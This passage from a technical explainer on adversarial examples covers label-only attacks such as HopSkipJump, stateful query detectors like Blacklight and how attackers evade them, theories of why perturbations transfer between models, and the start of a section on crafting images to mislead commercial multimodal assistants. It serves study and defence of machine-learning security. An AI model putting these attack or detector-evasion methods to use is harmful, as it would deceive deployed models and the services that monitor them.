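| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |

The Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it took 1.2 million queries per image. Most attackers could stop much earlier. One targeted attack started from an image of a Dalmatian, and the original image was of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. The final changes, about a twelfth of a brightness level, are so small that they would be lost if the image were saved as an ordinary file.

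Like the Square Attack, the Boundary Attack gets round gradient masking. It succeeded on networks trained with defensive distillation. On MNIST, the perturbations it needed were fairly similar with and without distillation, but on CIFAR-10 distillation more than doubled the squared change, making the perturbation about one and a half times as long. Brendel and colleagues nonetheless describe the perturbations as fairly similar.

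### Brands and celebrities

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. Liu and colleagues had earlier fooled a Clarifai service without querying it while preparing their images. Brendel and colleagues queried the models throughout their attack, but used only the top name in each answer and ignored the confidence scores that Clarifai also returned.

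They cropped photographs with a clearly visible logo or face to 100 × 100 pixels and tried to make the model report a different name or none. Getting no name is probably easier, since the attacker only has to make the logo or face unrecognisable to the model.

The attack produced adversarial examples for both models, but Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the public ImageNet networks. A few images, including logos of Shell and SAP, needed changes as small as those on ImageNet. Most needed a squared change between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels per pixel. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge slightly noticeable noise in some results. They show five examples for each model and give no success rate, so their test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how often.

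### HopSkipJump

When a step in the Boundary Attack fails, the attacker discards it, even though the model's label shows which side of the boundary that point is on. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both the failures and the successes to estimate the boundary's orientation.

For an untargeted attack, let S(x′) be the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the correct class, so that S is zero on the boundary. The attacker sees only the sign of S, written φ(x′), which is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one.

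Now take a point x′ on the boundary and a random direction u of length 1. For a small distance δ,

S(x′ + δu) ≈ S(x′) + δ · (∇S · u) = δ · (∇S · u)

because S(x′) is zero. The label at x′ + δu therefore shows whether u points towards the wrong class or the correct one. If the attacker reverses every direction that leads to the correct class, all the directions lean towards ∇S, and their average gives an estimate of where ∇S points:

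v = (1/B) · Σᵢ φ(x′ + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

Here B is the number of random directions. The formula resembles the random-direction estimates used in score-based attacks, with +1 or −1 in place of the score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the expected direction approaches the true one as δ shrinks.

The estimate works only at the boundary. Further away, all the nearby points have the same label, and the average contains nothing but noise. Each round of the attack therefore has three parts:

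1. Find the boundary between the current image and the original by binary search, halving the gap with each query.
2. Estimate the direction v from the labels of random points around the boundary point.
3. Step along v, into the region where the target is wrong. The first step to try is the current distance from the original divided by the square root of the round number. If the label there is correct, halve the step until it is wrong.

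A two-pixel example shows why a step away from the boundary helps. The original image is at (0, 0), pixel values have no limits, and the target misclassifies any image (a, b) where 3a + 4b is greater than 10. The boundary point closest to the original is (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of 2. The attacker doesn't know this and starts from (5, 0).

Binary search finds the boundary at (3.33, 0), a distance of 3.33. The attacker then queries four points very close to it. The points to the right and above get the wrong label, and the points to the left and below get the correct one. The attacker reverses the left and downward directions and adds all four, which gives (2, 2), at 45 degrees. The true direction is (3, 4), at about 53 degrees, so the estimate is off by about 8 degrees.

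A step of 3.33 along the diagonal leads to (5.69, 2.36), which is further from the original than before. But a binary search from there approaches the original from a better angle and meets the boundary at (2.15, 0.89), which is 2.32 from the original. A second round with the same four directions reduces the distance to 2.15.

A real image has far more directions to choose from. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright use 100 random points in the first round and increase the number with the square root of the round number. Each binary search takes about 26 queries with their settings for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

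As with ZOO, these settings would fail on a commercial service because of rounding. The distance δ is the current distance from the original divided by the number of values in the image, which is 150,528 for such a photograph. At a distance of 10, each random point differs from the boundary point by less than a thousandth of a brightness level in a typical pixel. A real attacker would need a larger δ, which would give a rougher estimate.

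### Distances at a fixed number of queries

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on several networks. The table gives the median Euclidean distance between the adversarial and original images for two of these networks, both ResNets. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Data and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
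| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. A distance of 0.84 corresponds to a change of about half a brightness level per pixel value.

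Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult. HopSkipJump's typical image still differed from the original by about 47 levels per pixel value after 1,000 queries, and by about 7 after 20,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a randomly chosen starting photograph can lead the search into a poor region that it doesn't escape.

The HopSkipJump paper also says that its attack rivals white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But this compares untargeted HopSkipJump with targeted white-box attacks, which have a harder task. The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-10, where targeted HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match targeted white-box attacks.

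### Searching in a compressed space

Later attacks were designed to need fewer queries. QEBA estimates the boundary's direction using a limited set of patterns instead of all possible pixel changes. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat near the image. CGBA allows for curved boundaries by searching along a semicircle from the current boundary point to the original image. The search can't move further from the original, because no point on the semicircle is further away than the current one.

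Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, run CGBA's search on a compressed version of the photograph. They use an autoencoder, a network whose encoder E turns an image into a shorter list of numbers and whose decoder G turns the list back into an image. The attacker changes the list from z₀ = E(x) to z, decodes both lists, and adds the difference to the original photograph:

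x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

Decoded images tend to be blurry. Using only the difference between two of them leaves the fine detail of the original in place.

The table shows average distances after 10,000 queries on ImageNet. Sign-OPT is another label-only method, from 2020, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Target and goal | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | CGBA | Latent Geometric Chords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
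| ResNet-50, untargeted | 4.66 | 4.72 | 9.45 | 2.38 |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 2.55 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 3.08 |
| ViT, untargeted | 4.61 | 4.30 | 1.71 | 3.10 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 21.63 | 69.56 | 77.88 | 12.85 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 17.30 | 55.78 | 81.26 | 10.00 |
| ViT, targeted | 10.72 | 64.98 | 13.71 | 6.34 |

The new method did best in all three targeted tests, but older methods beat it in untargeted attacks on VGG-16 and ViT. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, Khine and colleagues report a sixfold reduction in perturbation size relative to CGBA, which did worst in that test. The reduction relative to HopSkipJump was about 40%, and with only 1,000 queries HopSkipJump did slightly better than the new method.

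These distances aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. Against ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median distance after 5,000 queries in an untargeted attack was 5.84 in the new test and 2.30 in the original.

Unlike the other methods, the new one also has the help of an autoencoder already trained on ImageNet. For targeted attacks, Khine and colleagues sometimes adjust the starting point by following the gradient of a classifier's loss, but they don't name the classifier. If it is the model under attack, the method uses more than labels; otherwise, the attacker needs a surrogate model.

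### Thousands of nearly identical pictures

Rate limits alone won't stop these attacks. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, enough for an attacker to send 20,000 queries in about 11 minutes. But all these attacks send long runs of very similar images, so a service that keeps a record of past queries can look for that pattern.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that does this for each account. A neural network turns every query into 256 numbers. It is trained to produce similar numbers for an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

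They set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would cause a false alarm if someone sent the whole collection in random order. Even this rate could be too high, because one false alarm is enough for a customer to lose their account. If the rate held for real traffic, a customer who sent 10,000 photographs would expect about ten.

The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time in their tests, but it needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off the detector 288 times. That is one alarm for every 51 queries, almost as soon as an account had sent the 50 images needed for comparison. The attacker would have to open a new account after each alarm, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to open. Opening 288 accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a new credit card, but it may not be if each takes only an email address.

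An attacker could also keep a single account and wait for the service to delete old queries. The best attack that Chen, Carlini and Wagner devised against their own detector set it off 97 times. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, waiting for them to be deleted after each alarm would take over a year. If it kept only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push the old ones out by submitting unrelated images, which would raise the total cost of the attack from $20 to about $1,500.

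### Comparing queries across accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, argue that banning accounts is the wrong response, because attackers can open more accounts and continue where they left off, while a false alarm badly harms an honest customer. Their detector compares each query with recent queries from all customers and rejects only the suspicious ones.

Comparing whole images would take too long. On Li and colleagues' server, checking one ImageNet photograph against a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead makes a short fingerprint of each image:

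1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 brightness levels, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Put all the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet).
3. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, which gives the same output for the same run but an unrelated output if the run changes at all. A secret value mixed into the calculation stops outsiders from predicting the result.
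4. Keep the 50 highest numbers.

Blacklight flags a new query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with an earlier one. Fingerprints of unrelated photographs share almost no numbers, but two successive attack images usually have nearly the same fingerprint, because a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,053 runs and changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of them.

| Attack | Data | Average queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
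|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 28 | 68.8% |
| Boundary Attack | ImageNet | 48 | 94.9% |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 96.4% |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 7 | 98.3% |

When Blacklight rejected every flagged query, none of these attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-alarm rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. Spreading the queries over many accounts doesn't help, because Blacklight checks queries regardless of which account sent them. An attacker could wait for the service to clear its records, but if it did so once a day, HopSkipJump would take about three years to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier.

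Li and colleagues also report that the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries. This follows almost directly from its design, because it clears an account's history after each alarm and then needs 50 more images before it can raise another. It can therefore flag at most about one query in 51. Its designers intended accounts to be closed at the first alarm, whereas Blacklight has to catch nearly every query.

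Neither detector can recognise an adversarial example that an attacker made on a surrogate and sends only once. Blacklight would also have less evidence of an attack that needed fewer queries. When Li and colleagues simulated a Boundary Attack that took only ten queries, Blacklight detected it 48% of the time.

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar et al., 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) recounts how attackers who knew about the early detectors later found ways to defeat them.

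### A detector from June 2026

Some honest customers also send nearly identical images. A fixed security camera, for example, may record the same empty car park all night. Lee and colleagues try to tell such customers from attackers by looking at the target model's scores as well as the images. The service can see these scores even when it returns only labels.

Their detector uses randomised fingerprints to collect groups of at least 15 similar queries. It then tracks the target model's confidence in the class that the model gave to the first image of the group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this confidence tends to drift in a pattern. For unrelated variations on one scene, it should vary randomly. The detector distinguishes the two cases with a standard statistical test for correlation over time.

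Lee and colleagues tested the detector on five attacks, hiding the first 50 queries of each attack among ordinary photographs and stills from video cameras. One was a version of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight. These are the results on ImageNet, with Blacklight on its recommended settings:

| Attack | New detector: attack queries detected | New detector: false-alarm rate | Blacklight: attack queries detected | Blacklight: false-alarm rate |
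|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 9% | 83% | 49% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 4% | 98% | 37% |
| HopSkipJump, modified | 100% | 7% | 91% | 41% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 3% | 94% | 37% |
| SimBA | 100% | 7% | 87% | 46% |

On CIFAR-10, the new detector found every attack query and raised no false alarms. Its false-alarm rate averaged 6% on ImageNet and reached 9% in the Boundary Attack test, though Lee and colleagues summarise it as at most 6%. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which its designers had not included in their own tests.

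It is unclear what the 6% measures. Lee and colleagues define the false-alarm rate for this test as the share of flagged queries that came from honest customers, and the detection rate as the share that came from attackers. Those two rates would have to add up to 100%, but the reported figures don't. If 6% is the share of honest queries that the detector flags, a service with a million honest queries a day would raise 60,000 false alarms. If 6% is the share of alarms that are false, that share would rise in normal traffic, where attacks are rarer than in the test. With the same honest traffic and a hundredth as many attack queries, it would be about 86%.

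The researchers had also shuffled the camera stills, which removes any gradual change, such as fading daylight, that might look like an attacker's drift. In a separate test they kept the stills in order, and the detector flagged none of 100 sequences of 50 images.

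## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

Transfer attacks work because separately trained models make some of the same mistakes. It isn't obvious why they do, since a large network can fit the same data with many different sets of weights, and two training runs could produce models with quite different weaknesses. Researchers first attributed these shared mistakes to the structure of the models, and later to the data.

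### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their linear account of adversarial examples to explain why they transfer between models. A linear classifier trained on two different samples of digits ends up with nearly the same weights both times. If neural networks behave much like that classifier, they are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions as it is. A perturbation then only has to point roughly along the target model's gradient and be large enough to fool it.

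On this account, models should often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about images close to a stored template. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network matched the maxout network's wrong digit in 54.3% of the cases where those two were both wrong. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would match 11% of the time.

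The RBF figure complicates the linear explanation, because that network was meant to be non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and conclude that it behaves partly linearly too. But almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0, so some agreement would occur without linearity. They accept that their explanation does not cover every shared mistake.

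"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether the weaknesses come from chance events in training, using a combination of twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds. The combination had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% on examples aimed at just one, so the random seed made very little difference.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes from its tests that the premise of the linear account is false. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the output changes at a constant rate within a small region of inputs and the rate changes at the region's edge. If the premise held exactly, an image and its adversarial example would lie in the same region. In the tests, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than paths in random directions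 did.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the number of crossings doesn't show how much the rate changes at each one. If those changes are small, a perturbation can cross many small regions while the network stays close to linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted a maxout network's scores for one digit as the perturbation grew, and the scores followed long, nearly straight lines.

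### Gradients that point the same way

The team that copied MetaMind's digit classifier tested whether a surrogate's gradient agrees with its target's. If two networks' gradients had the same sign at every pixel, the fast gradient sign method would produce the same perturbation for both. The team counted how often each pixel's sign was positive in both networks, and compared the counts with those expected if the networks were independent. The chi-square statistic, which grows with the difference, was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the surrogates, and 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is.

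These scores rule out independence, but they don't identify the best surrogate. The surrogate with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score, and the one with the highest score ranked only sixth of nine for transfer. All the surrogates had learned from the target's labels, so some agreement was expected.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how agreement between gradients affects an attack. Let J be the target's loss and Ĵ the surrogate's. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ · ∇J. An attacker with a Euclidean budget ε who can see only the surrogate takes the whole step along the surrogate's gradient:

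δ = ε · ∇Ĵ / ‖∇Ĵ‖

The target's loss therefore rises by

ΔJ ≈ ε · (∇Ĵ · ∇J) / ‖∇Ĵ‖ = ε · ‖∇J‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has θ = 0 and gets the full ε · ‖∇J‖.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (1, 0). The target's gradient has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.6. A perturbation of length 1 raises the target's loss by 5 if it follows the target's gradient, as in a white-box attack, and by 3 if it follows the surrogate's, as in a transfer attack. The transfer attack also raises the loss by 5 if its perturbation has length 1.67, which is why enlarging a perturbation helps it transfer.

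The formula separates the target's vulnerability, ‖∇J‖, from its alignment with the surrogate, cos θ. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If training on a different sample of data would greatly change the surrogate's loss surface, a high point the attacker finds on it may not exist on the target's.

They tested all three factors on classifiers that distinguish 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker sent no queries. They also trained a simple and a more complex version of each type of model. The complex versions had larger gradients and were easier to fool, but the simple versions were better surrogates on average. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked about as well. Alignment also correlated with how close the transfer attack came to the white-box attack.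 The main findings held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could only add features to a program, up to 30 out of 5,000.

These tests also help explain why transferred digits fool decision trees so easily. One tree in a random forest (a group of trees that vote) checked whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 (black) to 0.028. Trees take their thresholds from values in the training data, so the threshold for a pixel that is usually black can be just above 0. Random forests resisted the malware attack much better because it changed too few features to affect most of the trees.

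An attacker can't calculate θ without the target's gradient, so the practical advice is to choose a simple surrogate with a smooth loss. Mild adversarial training may improve some surrogates for the same reason. But the formula doesn't explain why two models' gradients align.

### How many directions two models share

The gradient is only one of the directions that can lead to a mistake. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated how many independent directions do so, and how many of these directions two models share.

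Suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the model changes its answer. By the same linear approximation, a perturbation of length ε works if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least

α = γ / (ε · ‖∇J‖)

(The paper prints this fraction upside down.) If the directions are at right angles to one another, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. The number of directions k therefore can't exceed 1/α². Tramèr and colleagues prove that k can reach 1/α², rounded down, if the image has at least that many dimensions. If the budget is five times what a step straight along the gradient would need, α is 0.2 and there are 25 directions. With half that budget, there are six.

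They applied the method to MNIST with perturbations of length 5, about three times as long as the smallest ones that Szegedy's team had found for neural networks. They also tested random mixtures of the directions they found.

| Average per digit, or share of mixtures | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the surrogate | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
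| Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The paper's abstract describes the space as having about 25 dimensions, but this holds only for the fully connected pair. The convolutional networks shared a space of about two dimensions. Both numbers would be smaller with a smaller perturbation budget.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries lie. For two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original digit in the direction of the attack, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the surrogate's. A perturbation about a fifth longer than the minimum needed to fool the surrogate would therefore usually fool both. The boundaries of most pairs of models were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit from another class, so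 the models had learned similar boundaries overall.

### An attack that uses no model

If models resemble one another because they learn from similar data, an attacker might be able to work from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s in MNIST, did the same for the 7s, and used the difference between the two averages to move each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, without a gradient or a surrogate model.

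| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Some of the shifted digits contained a faint trace of the other class, but people could still recognize them. The convolutional network resisted best, perhaps because it relies less on the overall difference between the two averages.

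A second experiment showed that two vulnerable models can have different weaknesses. At first, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and get the right answer every time.

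After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but ordinary perturbations fooled only the linear model, and a change of sign in the two pixels fooled only the quadratic one. Transfer therefore depends on whether the models use the same clues, as well as on whether each is vulnerable.

### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such clues exist in ordinary photographs. They call any numerical property of an image a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

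E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Here E is the average over all images. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has done their worst within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature can predict the class accurately and still be easy to attack. Suppose one feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed, the first identifies 84% of animals correctly and the second 98%, so training a network for accuracy favors the second. But if an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2 toward the wrong class, accuracy falls to 79% with the first feature and 2% with the second.

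To find out whether real perturbations change features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a wrong target class. In one version, the target is random. In the other, it depends on the true class, so that every dog, for example, becomes a "frog".
3. Perturb each image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
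4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the collection now looks entirely mislabelled.
5. Train a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 0.5, which is an average change of about two brightness levels out of 255. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

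| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets are the more striking case, because a network that learned only from what a person can see in those images would call every ordinary dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network recognised 43.7% of ordinary images, against 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds in unaltered photographs. The perturbation that turned a dog into a "frog" presumably contained patterns that are also found in real photographs of frogs.

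If such patterns are in the data, models trained on similar data will tend to learn them, and a perturbation that changes them will fool all the models that did. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The sample is small, but the result directly links transfer to how much a model can learn from the perturbations.

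They also built a collection of the opposite kind, using a network with adversarial training. They altered unrelated images until these produced the same output in the network's last internal layer as the originals did. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a classifier that was fairly accurate even under attack. Repeating the process with an ordinary network in the first step produced a classifier that was accurate but had almost no robustness. The data therefore affects vulnerability even when the training method stays the same.

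### Objections to the experiment

A targeted attack may also slightly change features that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, so part of the random-target result comes from faint but ordinary visual clues. With fixed targets it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-target result is the stronger evidence. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so he explains a larger share than he suggests.

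Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained a target network f and ten others of the same design with different starting weights, f₁ to f₁₀. He then looked for perturbations that minimise

J(f, x′, t) + average over i of J(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class y. He tested the results on a newly trained network that was not used in the search.

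| Perturbations | Fool the target network | Fool a new network | Accuracy after training on them with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, standard attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Maximum norm, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Euclidean, standard attack | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Euclidean, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations still fooled the target almost every time, but they hardly ever transferred to other models. A network trained on the perturbed images learned only their visible content. More than 70% of the time, it gave an object the wrong label that the training data had attached to that kind of object. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, meaning quirks of one model's weights.

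In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never meant to deny this. They had claimed only that standard attacks change useful features, so fixing bugs would not be enough to make models robust. They also point out that when Nakkiran's examples stopped transferring to other models, they also stopped being useful as training data, as the feature account predicts.

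The evidence gives less support to another claim in Engstrom and colleagues' reply, that networks trained on their fixed-target images relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. Nakkiran found the same with standard Euclidean perturbations, by 33.2% to 27.3%. With standard maximum-norm perturbations, however, the networks relied more on the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%, so the result depends on the attack.

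In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that the perturbations are unnecessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on what the first network learned, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

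Engstrom and colleagues answer that such copying supports their view. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the new network learns to associate green with frogs, which is a real but unreliable clue. Nakkiran's result also counts against copying as a full explanation. The first network labeled his images in the same way, yet the new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from them.

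Two further papers examine what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns that happen to occur in a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard of usefulness, under which a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from the features alone. It concludes that the fragile features are less useful than natural ones by this standard.

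### Tests on people

If perturbations contain real information about the target class, they might also affect human vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They made targeted examples against ten ImageNet networks at once, giving each network a first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does.

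Each participant saw a picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short any further processing. They then had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The pictures came in four kinds:

- unaltered photographs;
- photographs with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair, such as a cat altered to look like a dog to the networks;
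- photographs with the same kind of perturbation turned upside down;
- photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two classes.

The upside-down perturbations show whether people make mistakes merely because the picture is noisier. The last kind is the most informative because neither answer is correct, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain a consistent preference for the class the attacker chose.

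Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. The changes were large enough for participants to notice, at 32 brightness levels out of 255, or 40 for the last kind of picture. They chose the size so that someone with unlimited time would still recognise the original object. The effect is therefore a bias in hurried choices between two options, which is much weaker than the same perturbations' effect on a network.

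Several of the same researchers later reported, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), that subtle perturbations influence people too, even though an observer might dismiss them as harmless flaws in the picture. Both studies suggest that the perturbations contain information about the target class that isn't specific to artificial networks.

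Experiments that ask people to predict a machine's answer have given less consistent results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably anticipated the machine's label for a wide range of pictures, including ones that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. In five further experiments, it dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and possible answers. People may have been making educated guesses from colour and other superficial clues. This evidence bears less directly on transfer, because someone can guess what a machine will answer without being fooled themselves.

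### Telling features from bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes up Nakkiran's distinction and argues that the feature account leaves out perturbations that don't directly use fragile features. It calls these "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. On this view, a model can have both fragile features and bugs, and researchers should not treat all adversarial examples as one phenomenon.

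With more or cleaner data, bugs that come from overfitting should become rarer, but models should still tend to use a fragile feature that really does predict the class. As an example of the first case, Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish slightly noisy all-black and all-white images, 10% of which were mislabelled. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to fool it on almost every image.

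The linear account and the feature account both predict gradient alignment, so observing it can't show which is right. They differ on when transfer should fail. If near-linearity is the main cause, strongly non-linear models should share few mistakes even when they learn from the same data. If shared features are the cause, adversarial examples should still transfer between non-linear models, but fail to transfer between models that rely on different features, as happened when Tramèr and colleagues altered the two central pixels. That experiment used an artificial feature, and they leave open whether any natural dataset has the same property.

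An attacker who never queries the target depends on weaknesses that the target shares with other models, while one who queries it can also exploit bugs specific to that model. Removing only those bugs would therefore make query attacks harder but do little to stop transfer attacks.

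## Images that mislead commercial AI assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept photographs and answer in text. Their weights are secret, but an attacker can still craft images that fool open models and rely on transfer, the tendency of such images to fool other models too.

Unlike a classifier, an assistant has no fixed list of classes and can describe a photograph correctly in many ways. If an attacker makes the answer "a dog on a beach" less likely, the assistant may answer "a puppy by the sea", which is still correct. Researchers also have to decide which descriptions count as wrong, and the reported success rate depends heavily on that decision.

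The attacker doesn't know how the assistant processes images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers and a connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can use. Many open models use a public encoder such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. Companies rarely disclose which encoder their assistants use.

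### Moving an image's representation

The list of numbers that an encoder produces for a picture is the picture's representation. Pictures with similar content tend to have similar representations, so an attacker can use a second picture as the target instead of a class. The attacker takes several open encoders f₁, f₂ and so on, and looks for a small perturbation δ that makes the original x resemble the target picture z:

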